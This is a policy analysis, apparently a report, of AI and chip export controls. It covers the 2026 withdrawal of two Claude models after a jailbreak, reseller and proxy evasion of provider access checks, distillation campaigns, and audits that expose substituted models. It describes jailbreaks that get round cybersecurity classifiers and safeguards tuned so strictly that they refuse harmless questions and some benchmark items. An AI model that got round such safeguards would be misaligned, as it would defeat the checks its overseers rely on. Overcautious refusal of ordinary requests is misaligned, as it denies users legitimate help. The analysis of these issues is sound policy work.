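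Nvidia has also said that it wants no back doors or kill switches in its chips. Supporters of the bill reply in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids both, but the clause they quote only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring a kill switch. Without a kill switch, the government gives up the only practical way to disable a smuggled chip. But a kill switch would also be dangerous, because anyone who learned to operate it could shut down lawful data centres.

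The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections, and allows up to a year before the requirement begins. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise an owner can move equipment before the inspectors arrive. A data centre that knew the date could borrow servers for the day, much as Volkswagen exploited a test it knew in advance.

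The bill is now close to passing. In July 2026 senators included it and two other chip measures in the annual defence bill, and China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed to enter the final version. Congress had not voted on that version by December 4. One of the two other measures would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the second would restrict the machines that make advanced chips.

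### Failure or costly delay

The controls could be called a failure because smugglers may have supplied a third of China's AI computing power while the rules were in force. Smuggling grew from 2024 to 2025, and Epoch attributes part of the growth to tighter rules, which made smuggling more profitable. Smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in the roughly three months when the H20 needed a licence, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch.

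A third of the supply could be a smaller share of the demand, however. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that China was a $50 billion market for AI chips and was effectively closed to American companies. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the Supermicro case, Epoch's 280,000 smuggled chips for 2025 would have cost about $8.7 billion from the manufacturer. That is 17% of the market Huang described, or 7–47% across Epoch's interval. If his figure is a fair measure of a year's demand, b was probably well below one half for physical chips. The figure may well be too high, because Huang was arguing for permission to sell there and had reason to make the lost market sound large. Some of the $50 billion would also have gone to Chinese chipmakers.

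Epoch estimates that chips smuggled to China provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power. They make up about a third of China's total, so China would have only around 9% of the world's computing power, even counting the smuggled ones. Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese developer gets fewer for the same money.

The evidence therefore suggests that American rules have set China back rather than failed, though they aren't the only cause of the delay, because China also turned away H20s that it could have bought. The 880,000 chips that American companies had permission to sell are nearly twice Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If those sales went ahead, licensed exports could do more to end the shortage than smuggling has.

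The delay also gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Huang argues that this will make them stronger competitors, as the encryption controls did for Brokat, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. But designing a competitive AI chip and finding a factory that can make millions of them is far harder than writing encryption software, and the bill on chipmaking machines is meant to keep it difficult.

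## The June 2026 order to cut off foreign users of two Claude models

An AI company can withdraw a model on its own servers from every customer within hours, which officials can't do with smuggled chips. Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, this way on June 12, 2026, after the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign users. Officials were worried mainly about a fault in Fable's safeguards, so they were using an export control to deal with a defective product.

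### One model in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to offer to the public. It gave access only to selected cybersecurity teams and makers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

On June 9 Anthropic released a successor in two versions, which *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Fable 5 went on general sale with them. Anthropic gave the partners the more dangerous version because it had vetted them, and relied on the safeguards for everyone else.

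Fable's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and answers. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all customer traffic with these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

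Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict they were. The classifiers also hindered inspection. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. On the ProgramBench benchmark, Opus 4.8 took over every time.

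A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak lets the user work as if the safeguards did not exist. Before the release, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic said at the launch that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks.

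### Three days on the market

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak that made Fable give restricted information about cyberattacks. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

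Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

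The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable on June 9, and the company says nobody objected.

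Officials were also worried about who was using Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that they had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model. A source close to Anthropic said the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut it off without needing the threat. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company.

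### A private letter and a broad definition of "export"

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public rule or a period for comment. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

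The letter was so broad because export law covers more than shipments abroad. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving it to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, for example, counts as an export to Canada. The rule exempts permanent residents, but it still covered many of Anthropic's own staff.

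An order that covered only users abroad would have been much easier to follow, since Anthropic already blocked some countries, including China. It had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, even setting aside users who lie. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many business customers had also built Claude into their own software, so a foreign employee of an American company could use Fable without ever logging in to Anthropic. To block only foreign users, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees, so it cut off everyone instead.

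The department may not have had the power to issue this order. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an answer is not a "release" of the model, because the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules and has said that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The department could reply that access makes distillation possible, a risk Anthropic has warned about. But the rules exclude ready-to-run software from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

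Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis more plausible because some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would support banning those answers, but banning all foreign use would also require showing that Anthropic's filters could not block them. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered it.

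The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The department withdrew the controls a week later, long before a court was likely to decide whether they were lawful.

### How serious was the fault?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model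 it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a lot to gain from the result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Other security experts made a similar point in an open letter. If they are right, removing Fable prevented almost none of the harm described in the report, because an attacker could use another model.

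The government's case depended on what someone might extract later. Amazon had not extracted Mythos-level hacking skills, but the model behind the filters had them, and finding one way past the filters was some reason to fear a more serious one. An official told Axios that rival models were not a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. Sacks went further and said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon, which Anthropic's tests contradict.

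Officials also had a reason for delay that was separate from the jailbreak. One said the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). That could justify releasing a powerful model in stages, but it is a weaker reason for withdrawing one that the government had known about in advance and that people were already using.

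### Eighteen days of repairs

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and more meetings followed from June 15. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the order was based on and what Anthropic had to do to get it lifted. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

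On June 26 Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic no longer needed a licence but continued to consult the government about which other Glasswing partners should get Mythos 5.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That result is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a different technique. The classifier also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic did not say how many more. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it weakens the case for an emergency order over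 the old safeguards.

Anthropic committed to giving the government earlier access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assigning staff to help with the tests. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. It set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and invited outside researchers to submit their discoveries.

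Neither side had an agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

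- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and assign CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's account of its tests, the jailbreak that led to Fable being taken offline would probably have scored CJS-0.

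Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it before anyone else would have been serious. Today the same result would score zero, because every security scanner can find the flaw. This scoring is a sensible way to decide whether withdrawing one model would help. But as models improve, the same dangerous ability will score lower because more companies offer it. A regulator would also need to track the total risk from all their models.

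### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

On June 2, a week before Fable's release, President Trump had signed the executive order that made government review of new models voluntary. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the process. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

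The process was not due until August 1, so it was unfinished when Anthropic released Fable. Officials still complained that the company had failed to "honor" the order. The Commerce Department bypassed the order's voluntary approach by using its existing export powers. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

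OpenAI took the safer course in late June by limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 partners at the government's request. Quartz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. The government lifted the limits after CAISI tested the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI planned the general release for July 9, about two weeks after the limited release began.

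In practice this was a temporary form of pre-market approval, which OpenAI accepted partly because it had seen what could happen otherwise. The delay was almost as long as Fable's 18 days offline but far less disruptive, because nobody had yet built GPT-5.6 into their work.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, so they lost the improvement over those models, and businesses also lost the time they spent switching. Anthropic had promised subscribers two weeks of Fable at no extra cost, but they got less than four days before the shutdown. When Fable returned, most paid plans included it for another week, but only for up to half of their usage limits.

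CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order ended up hurting the people who defend computer networks. They lost Mythos 5 but probably still had access to a similar model, Mythos Preview, because Anthropic said the order left all its other models available. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as usually only comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, though it cost less than half as much.

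The damage to trust abroad may last longer. Politicians in France and Britain said the shutdown showed the danger of relying on technology that another government could switch off. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Brokat had used a similar selling point for its encryption in the 1990s. The order also undercut the Trump administration's programme to promote American AI exports, as the former White House adviser Dean Ball complained in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

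### Could a narrower order have worked?

Amazon's researchers did the inspection and found a fault within days of the release. Anthropic then corrected it for every user at once, so r in the inspection formula was 1. Many of the Volkswagen cars had no approved repair until more than three years after the road-test study. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That is largely true of downloadable software, but Anthropic's servers were a very effective chokepoint.

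The export order added pressure, and Anthropic might have moved more slowly without it. But the order had little to do with the fault, since it restricted only foreigners and anyone could have used the jailbreak, including an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order in full and kept selling the faulty version to Americans. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans.

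A recall of faulty safeguards should not have included Mythos 5, because the partners already had a version without the cybersecurity filters and had no need to bypass them. If officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos 5, they could have ordered Anthropic to remove particular customers or get approval for new ones.

Lutnick's letter of June 26 used roughly this approach. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter allowed access for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Vetting whole organisations meant the department didn't have to check each user's nationality. It could probably have done the same on June 12 for at least the best-known Glasswing partners, since Anthropic already had a list of them.

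That would not have worked for Fable, which had far too many users to vet. Officials could have taken the narrower step of setting a deadline for repairing the filter and requiring stricter filtering of programming and security requests until then. Anthropic could adjust how cautious its classifiers were without taking the model down. Users would have faced more refusals for a couple of weeks, as many did after July 1 anyway. Officials would still have needed the power to suspend Fable if Anthropic missed the deadline or somebody found a universal jailbreak.

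An export letter can require a licence for foreign access but can't set a safety standard for American users, so it is badly suited to managing a model's safety risks. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks both a standard way to assess such risks and proportionate remedies for them. Shortly before the order, Amodei had himself proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions, but Congress would have to create that power.

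## Resold and fraudulent access to AI services

Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in June 2026, but it already had several checks meant to keep out people in China and companies under Chinese control. OpenAI and Google also restrict access by region. A large resale trade now evades these rules, and a developer in China can often buy Claude for much less than Anthropic charges.

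### What the providers check

A customer's location is the simplest thing for an AI provider to check. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. OpenAI lists the countries where customers may use its API and warns that it may suspend anyone who uses or offers the service elsewhere. Google also limits its Gemini API to listed regions. These blocks depend heavily on the customer's IP address, which shows where a connection comes from but not necessarily where the customer is.

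Payment and phone checks add a little more control over who gets access. A new Claude account needs a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026). OpenAI requires phone verification for a customer's first API key but not for later ones (OpenAI, *What does phone verification look like?*).

In September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing organisations that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The rule would exclude a Singapore start-up owned by a Dublin holding company if a Shenzhen firm owned the holding company. The Commerce Department had taken a similar step with chips two years earlier. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent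 and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect. The rule was the first public ban of this kind by a major American AI company and could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

OpenAI was the first of the two to ask for identity documents. In April 2025 it described an ID check for organisations that wanted its most advanced models, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each person to one account or organisation. OpenAI may also ask a business for its registration number and how it plans to use the models.

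Anthropic followed in April 2026. It asks selected users for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It may ask when users try to use certain capabilities or during routine account checks. Even these documents would not have let Anthropic obey the June order, because most driving licences do not show the holder's nationality.

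### The resale market

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a trade in access to Claude that operates openly on Chinese shopping sites, GitHub and messaging apps. The trade centres on what Chinese developers call a *transfer station*, a server outside China that passes a customer's requests to Claude and sends back the answers, so Anthropic sees only the server. The customer usually pays one yuan for usage that Anthropic would sell for a dollar, and Qian puts the discount at 70–90%.

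Hardly anyone runs a whole resale operation alone. Some businesses supply accounts, others handle phone numbers or payments, and small retailers sell to individuals. If Anthropic shuts out one operator, its suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and that new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

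The identity checks have created a market for identities. Qian says, based on informal conversations and desk research, that agents recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to pass the checks in person. She describes customers ranging from professors to hobbyists, again based on informal conversations. There is a precedent in Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by scanning their irises, which had a black market where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30.

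Resellers can undercut Anthropic partly because they share flat-rate subscriptions among many customers and exploit discounts. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards. Resellers can also secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for, or sell copies of customers' conversations. Programming conversations are useful for training AI models because they contain real problems and answers that a person has checked. Qian based this account of the prices on public discussions, and wrote in May that nobody had verified whether resellers systematically sold conversations. In September Anthropic said that Chinese AI companies had bought transcripts from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

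Smuggled chips cost more than the manufacturer's price, but resold access to Claude costs less than the official price, so the checks have not made access expensive for an ordinary Chinese developer. However, the developer has to hand private code to a stranger and rely on a service that may disappear.

Chinese officials could do more about the trade than Anthropic can, because the operators advertise in Chinese and take payment through Chinese apps. Transfer stations break China's rules on registering AI services. But Qian says the government now has little interest in keeping its developers away from American models, and most small operators go unpunished.

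### Chinese AI companies and distillation

Most of the resellers' customers seem to want help with their own work, but the political dispute is about Chinese AI companies that allegedly used resold access to train competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises the larger figures Anthropic released in September.

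| Company | Exchanges in Anthropic's February report | Exchanges in its September report, from EconoTimes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
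| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total, even though Anthropic had started asking for identity documents in between. The two totals cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting these campaigns, but the identity checks did not stop them.

A single request in such a campaign, like an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, can look ordinary. Anthropic looks for the same kind of request arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would make good training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

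Anthropic attributed the campaigns itself. It linked accounts through IP addresses, payment methods and timing, traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It said other companies had corroborated some of this, but it described the evidence without publishing the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and used the same announcement to argue for chip export controls.

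OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a letter to a House committee, according to Defense One (2026). On April 23 the White House sent federal agencies a memo about campaigns, mainly from China, that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (quoted in ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). The memo named no companies. In it, the White House promised to help AI companies share information and detect distillation (Bloomberg Government, *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals*, 2026).

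Qian objects that Anthropic and the White House treated the proxies as a tool of a few AI companies, when those companies are only some of the customers in a much larger market. Her criticism is less fair to Anthropic, which had described commercial resellers that mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

In a joint advisory in September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies, including Alibaba and Z.AI, and said that the Chinese government probably knew about their distillation campaigns. The agencies also said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but one can't tell from these how much of a model's ability came from copied answers. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but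 OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. China's commerce ministry later called the US government's claims "groundless and legally unsound". A research centre at Fudan University described the accusations as part of a new round of technology controls, motivated by unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

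### Testing what the resellers sell

A reseller's customers cannot see which model answers their requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German cybersecurity centre, investigated resellers without the sellers' help. They started with papers from two AI conferences held in 2024 and found 92 projects with public code that used language models through an API. Of these, 21 used an unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched other public code for the same resellers and identified 17 services that 187 academic papers had used. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

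The researchers then tested three services in depth. Each sold access to the same eight models, for a total of 24 *endpoints*, or connections sold under a particular model's name. The researchers sent each endpoint questions that different models tend to answer differently and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised.

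To measure this method's error rate, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own and secretly substituted another model in three of them. The method wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. At that 3% rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

Only three of the eleven failures behind the 45.83% figure were endpoints that sold American models but matched something clearly weaker. Four others matched a newer or larger model from the same American company, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The remaining four involved models from DeepSeek, which Chinese customers hardly need a reseller to reach. The figure therefore does not mean that resellers passed off a cheap model as an expensive one almost half the time.

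Two of those three were advertised as GPT-5, but their answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open model. They still scored only about 2–8 percentage points below GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model that small could hardly come so close, so the method may have identified the wrong substitute, or the reseller may have switched between models.

The largest drop came in a test based on the American medical licensing exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Qian cites the drop as evidence of swapped models, but all three endpoints had passed the identity check for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money, which an identity check alone would miss.

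The audit ran from September to December 2025 and included no Claude models, so it provides little evidence about the market that Qian described. The three services were among the most popular with researchers, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend their results to the other 14. A reseller that passed the audit could also have changed models later.

This kind of inspection can warn customers, but it rarely leads to a repair or refund because most of the sellers are anonymous. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished their paper. Some other resellers now advertise that their models have passed verification, and independent sites offer to test them. Price did not predict accuracy, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a connection.

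The substitutions are partly good news for American officials, because someone who pays for GPT-5 and gets a small Chinese model has not bypassed the access restrictions. Counting the resellers' customers would therefore overstate b, the share of forbidden buyers who get access.

### What the checks still achieve

Imperfect access checks are more effective against harmful uses that require more access. In Anthropic's February figures, fraudulent accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each. At that rate, a company that wanted ten million exchanges would need about 14,000 accounts, which would cost money to replace and create a detectable pattern. Someone who wants help with one cyberattack may need only one account for a few hours.

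The checks also leave records that could support penalties outside the platform. Shared payment methods, for example, helped Anthropic link DeepSeek's accounts. In April a House committee approved a bill that would require the government to assess these campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Sanctions could do much more harm to Alibaba, which does business around the world, than to an anonymous reseller.

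The provider's records are much less useful for identifying an individual who buys access through a transfer station, because they show the reseller's details instead of the customer's. Qian points out that a terrorist could use the same route as a Chinese programmer. Providers can use patterns across accounts to detect bulk copying or spam more easily than to detect one careful person's questions.

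Providers can also suspend an account after selling access, whereas a chip exporter can't easily disable a chip that has already reached China. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted malicious operations in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. A suspension may stop an operation at a critical moment, but the people behind it can come back through a reseller.

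Anthropic's best reported result against distillation came from changing what Claude reveals. According to EconoTimes, the company said in October that early results showed new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90–99%. These safeguards don't depend on knowing a customer's real name. But the figures are early and come from Anthropic itself, and distillers will adapt. Fable 5 had classifiers against distillation when it launched in June, yet the security agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from it to train Kimi K3.

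The agencies also recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. This could work well against a company that collects millions of answers and cannot check them all. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would unknowingly pay full price for worse answers.

Resold access has also become a problem for ordinary cybersecurity. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It explained that hacking tools were widely available and that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency did not say how many attackers used each. If providers closed every reseller, some attackers would presumably switch to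 open models, which they can run without an account. The agency mainly advised fixing familiar weaknesses, since good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

### What honest customers give up

Customers whom Anthropic selects for an identity check must trust two companies with their documents. Persona, an outside firm, collects and holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data and discloses it to others only when the law requires. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, Persona also makes a template of the user's facial geometry, which counts as biometric data.

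A breach at a firm like Persona could expose customers of many companies at once. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that GAO has warned about concentrating sensitive identity data with such vendors. The article adds that Anthropic has not said what share of its users will face a check, so outsiders cannot estimate the total burden.

Some honest customers also fail the checks. In the forum post *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer said that OpenAI had rejected a first attempt even though the details matched the ID. In another thread, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a support reply said that OpenAI's staff could not reset a failed check or allow a second attempt. OpenAI now says that some customers may be able to retry or appeal, but that nobody can manually override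 a result. Customers who fail keep the access they already had. These two threads are not enough to establish how common such failures are.

Anthropic's safeguards against distillation affect customers who never face an identity check. The company said the safeguards could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. A business that sends Claude 10,000 requests a day could still have up to ten harmless requests blocked daily. Some developers also had to update their software. On September 24, Anthropic resumed charging for certain requests that the safeguards blocked.

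The regional blocks push some legitimate researchers towards unreliable resellers. Most of the researchers behind the 187 papers in the CISPA audit worked in places such as China, where they could not easily buy official access. As an illustration, Zhang and colleagues estimate that redoing 30% of the papers would cost $115,000–140,000. That sum is small, but it excludes any later work that relied on wrong results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that collaborators in supported countries could run the official tests for joint projects.

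People who sell account dealers the use of their faces may be harmed the most. Qian warns that criminals can reuse these people's identities to open bank accounts or apply for loans, leaving them to deal with the police and the debt.

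## Model weights: export rules for closed ones, free download of open ones

A customer who buys Claude through a reseller gets only the model's answers, and Anthropic can close the reseller's accounts. Somebody who has a model's weights needs no account and can run the model without the developer's filters or records. In January 2025 the American government announced that companies would need a licence to send the most advanced closed weights abroad, but it still let anyone publish weights for worldwide download.

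### The 2025 rule

The licence requirement was part of the Biden administration's framework for controlling advanced chips worldwide. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it applied to closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). BIS thought no model had reached the threshold yet but the most advanced ones soon would.

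The requirement formally covered every country, but companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could send weights to most places without applying for a license if they met security and reporting conditions. They could not send them to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS would review applications to send weights outside the trusted group with a presumption of refusal.

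BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American export rules. If a customer from outside the trusted countries trained a covered model on rented machines, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. BIS warned that it would treat a cloud company as having helped to break the law if its machines were involved in an unlicensed export. That offence doesn't require proof of intent.

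This BIS rule was more carefully drafted in one respect than the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The rule exempted regular employees of companies headquartered in trusted countries from the deemed-export requirement, so under the rule Anthropic's foreign engineers could have kept working on its models.

BIS exempted all open weights because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, which was sensible because there is little point in restricting a model's export when foreigners can download a better one for free.

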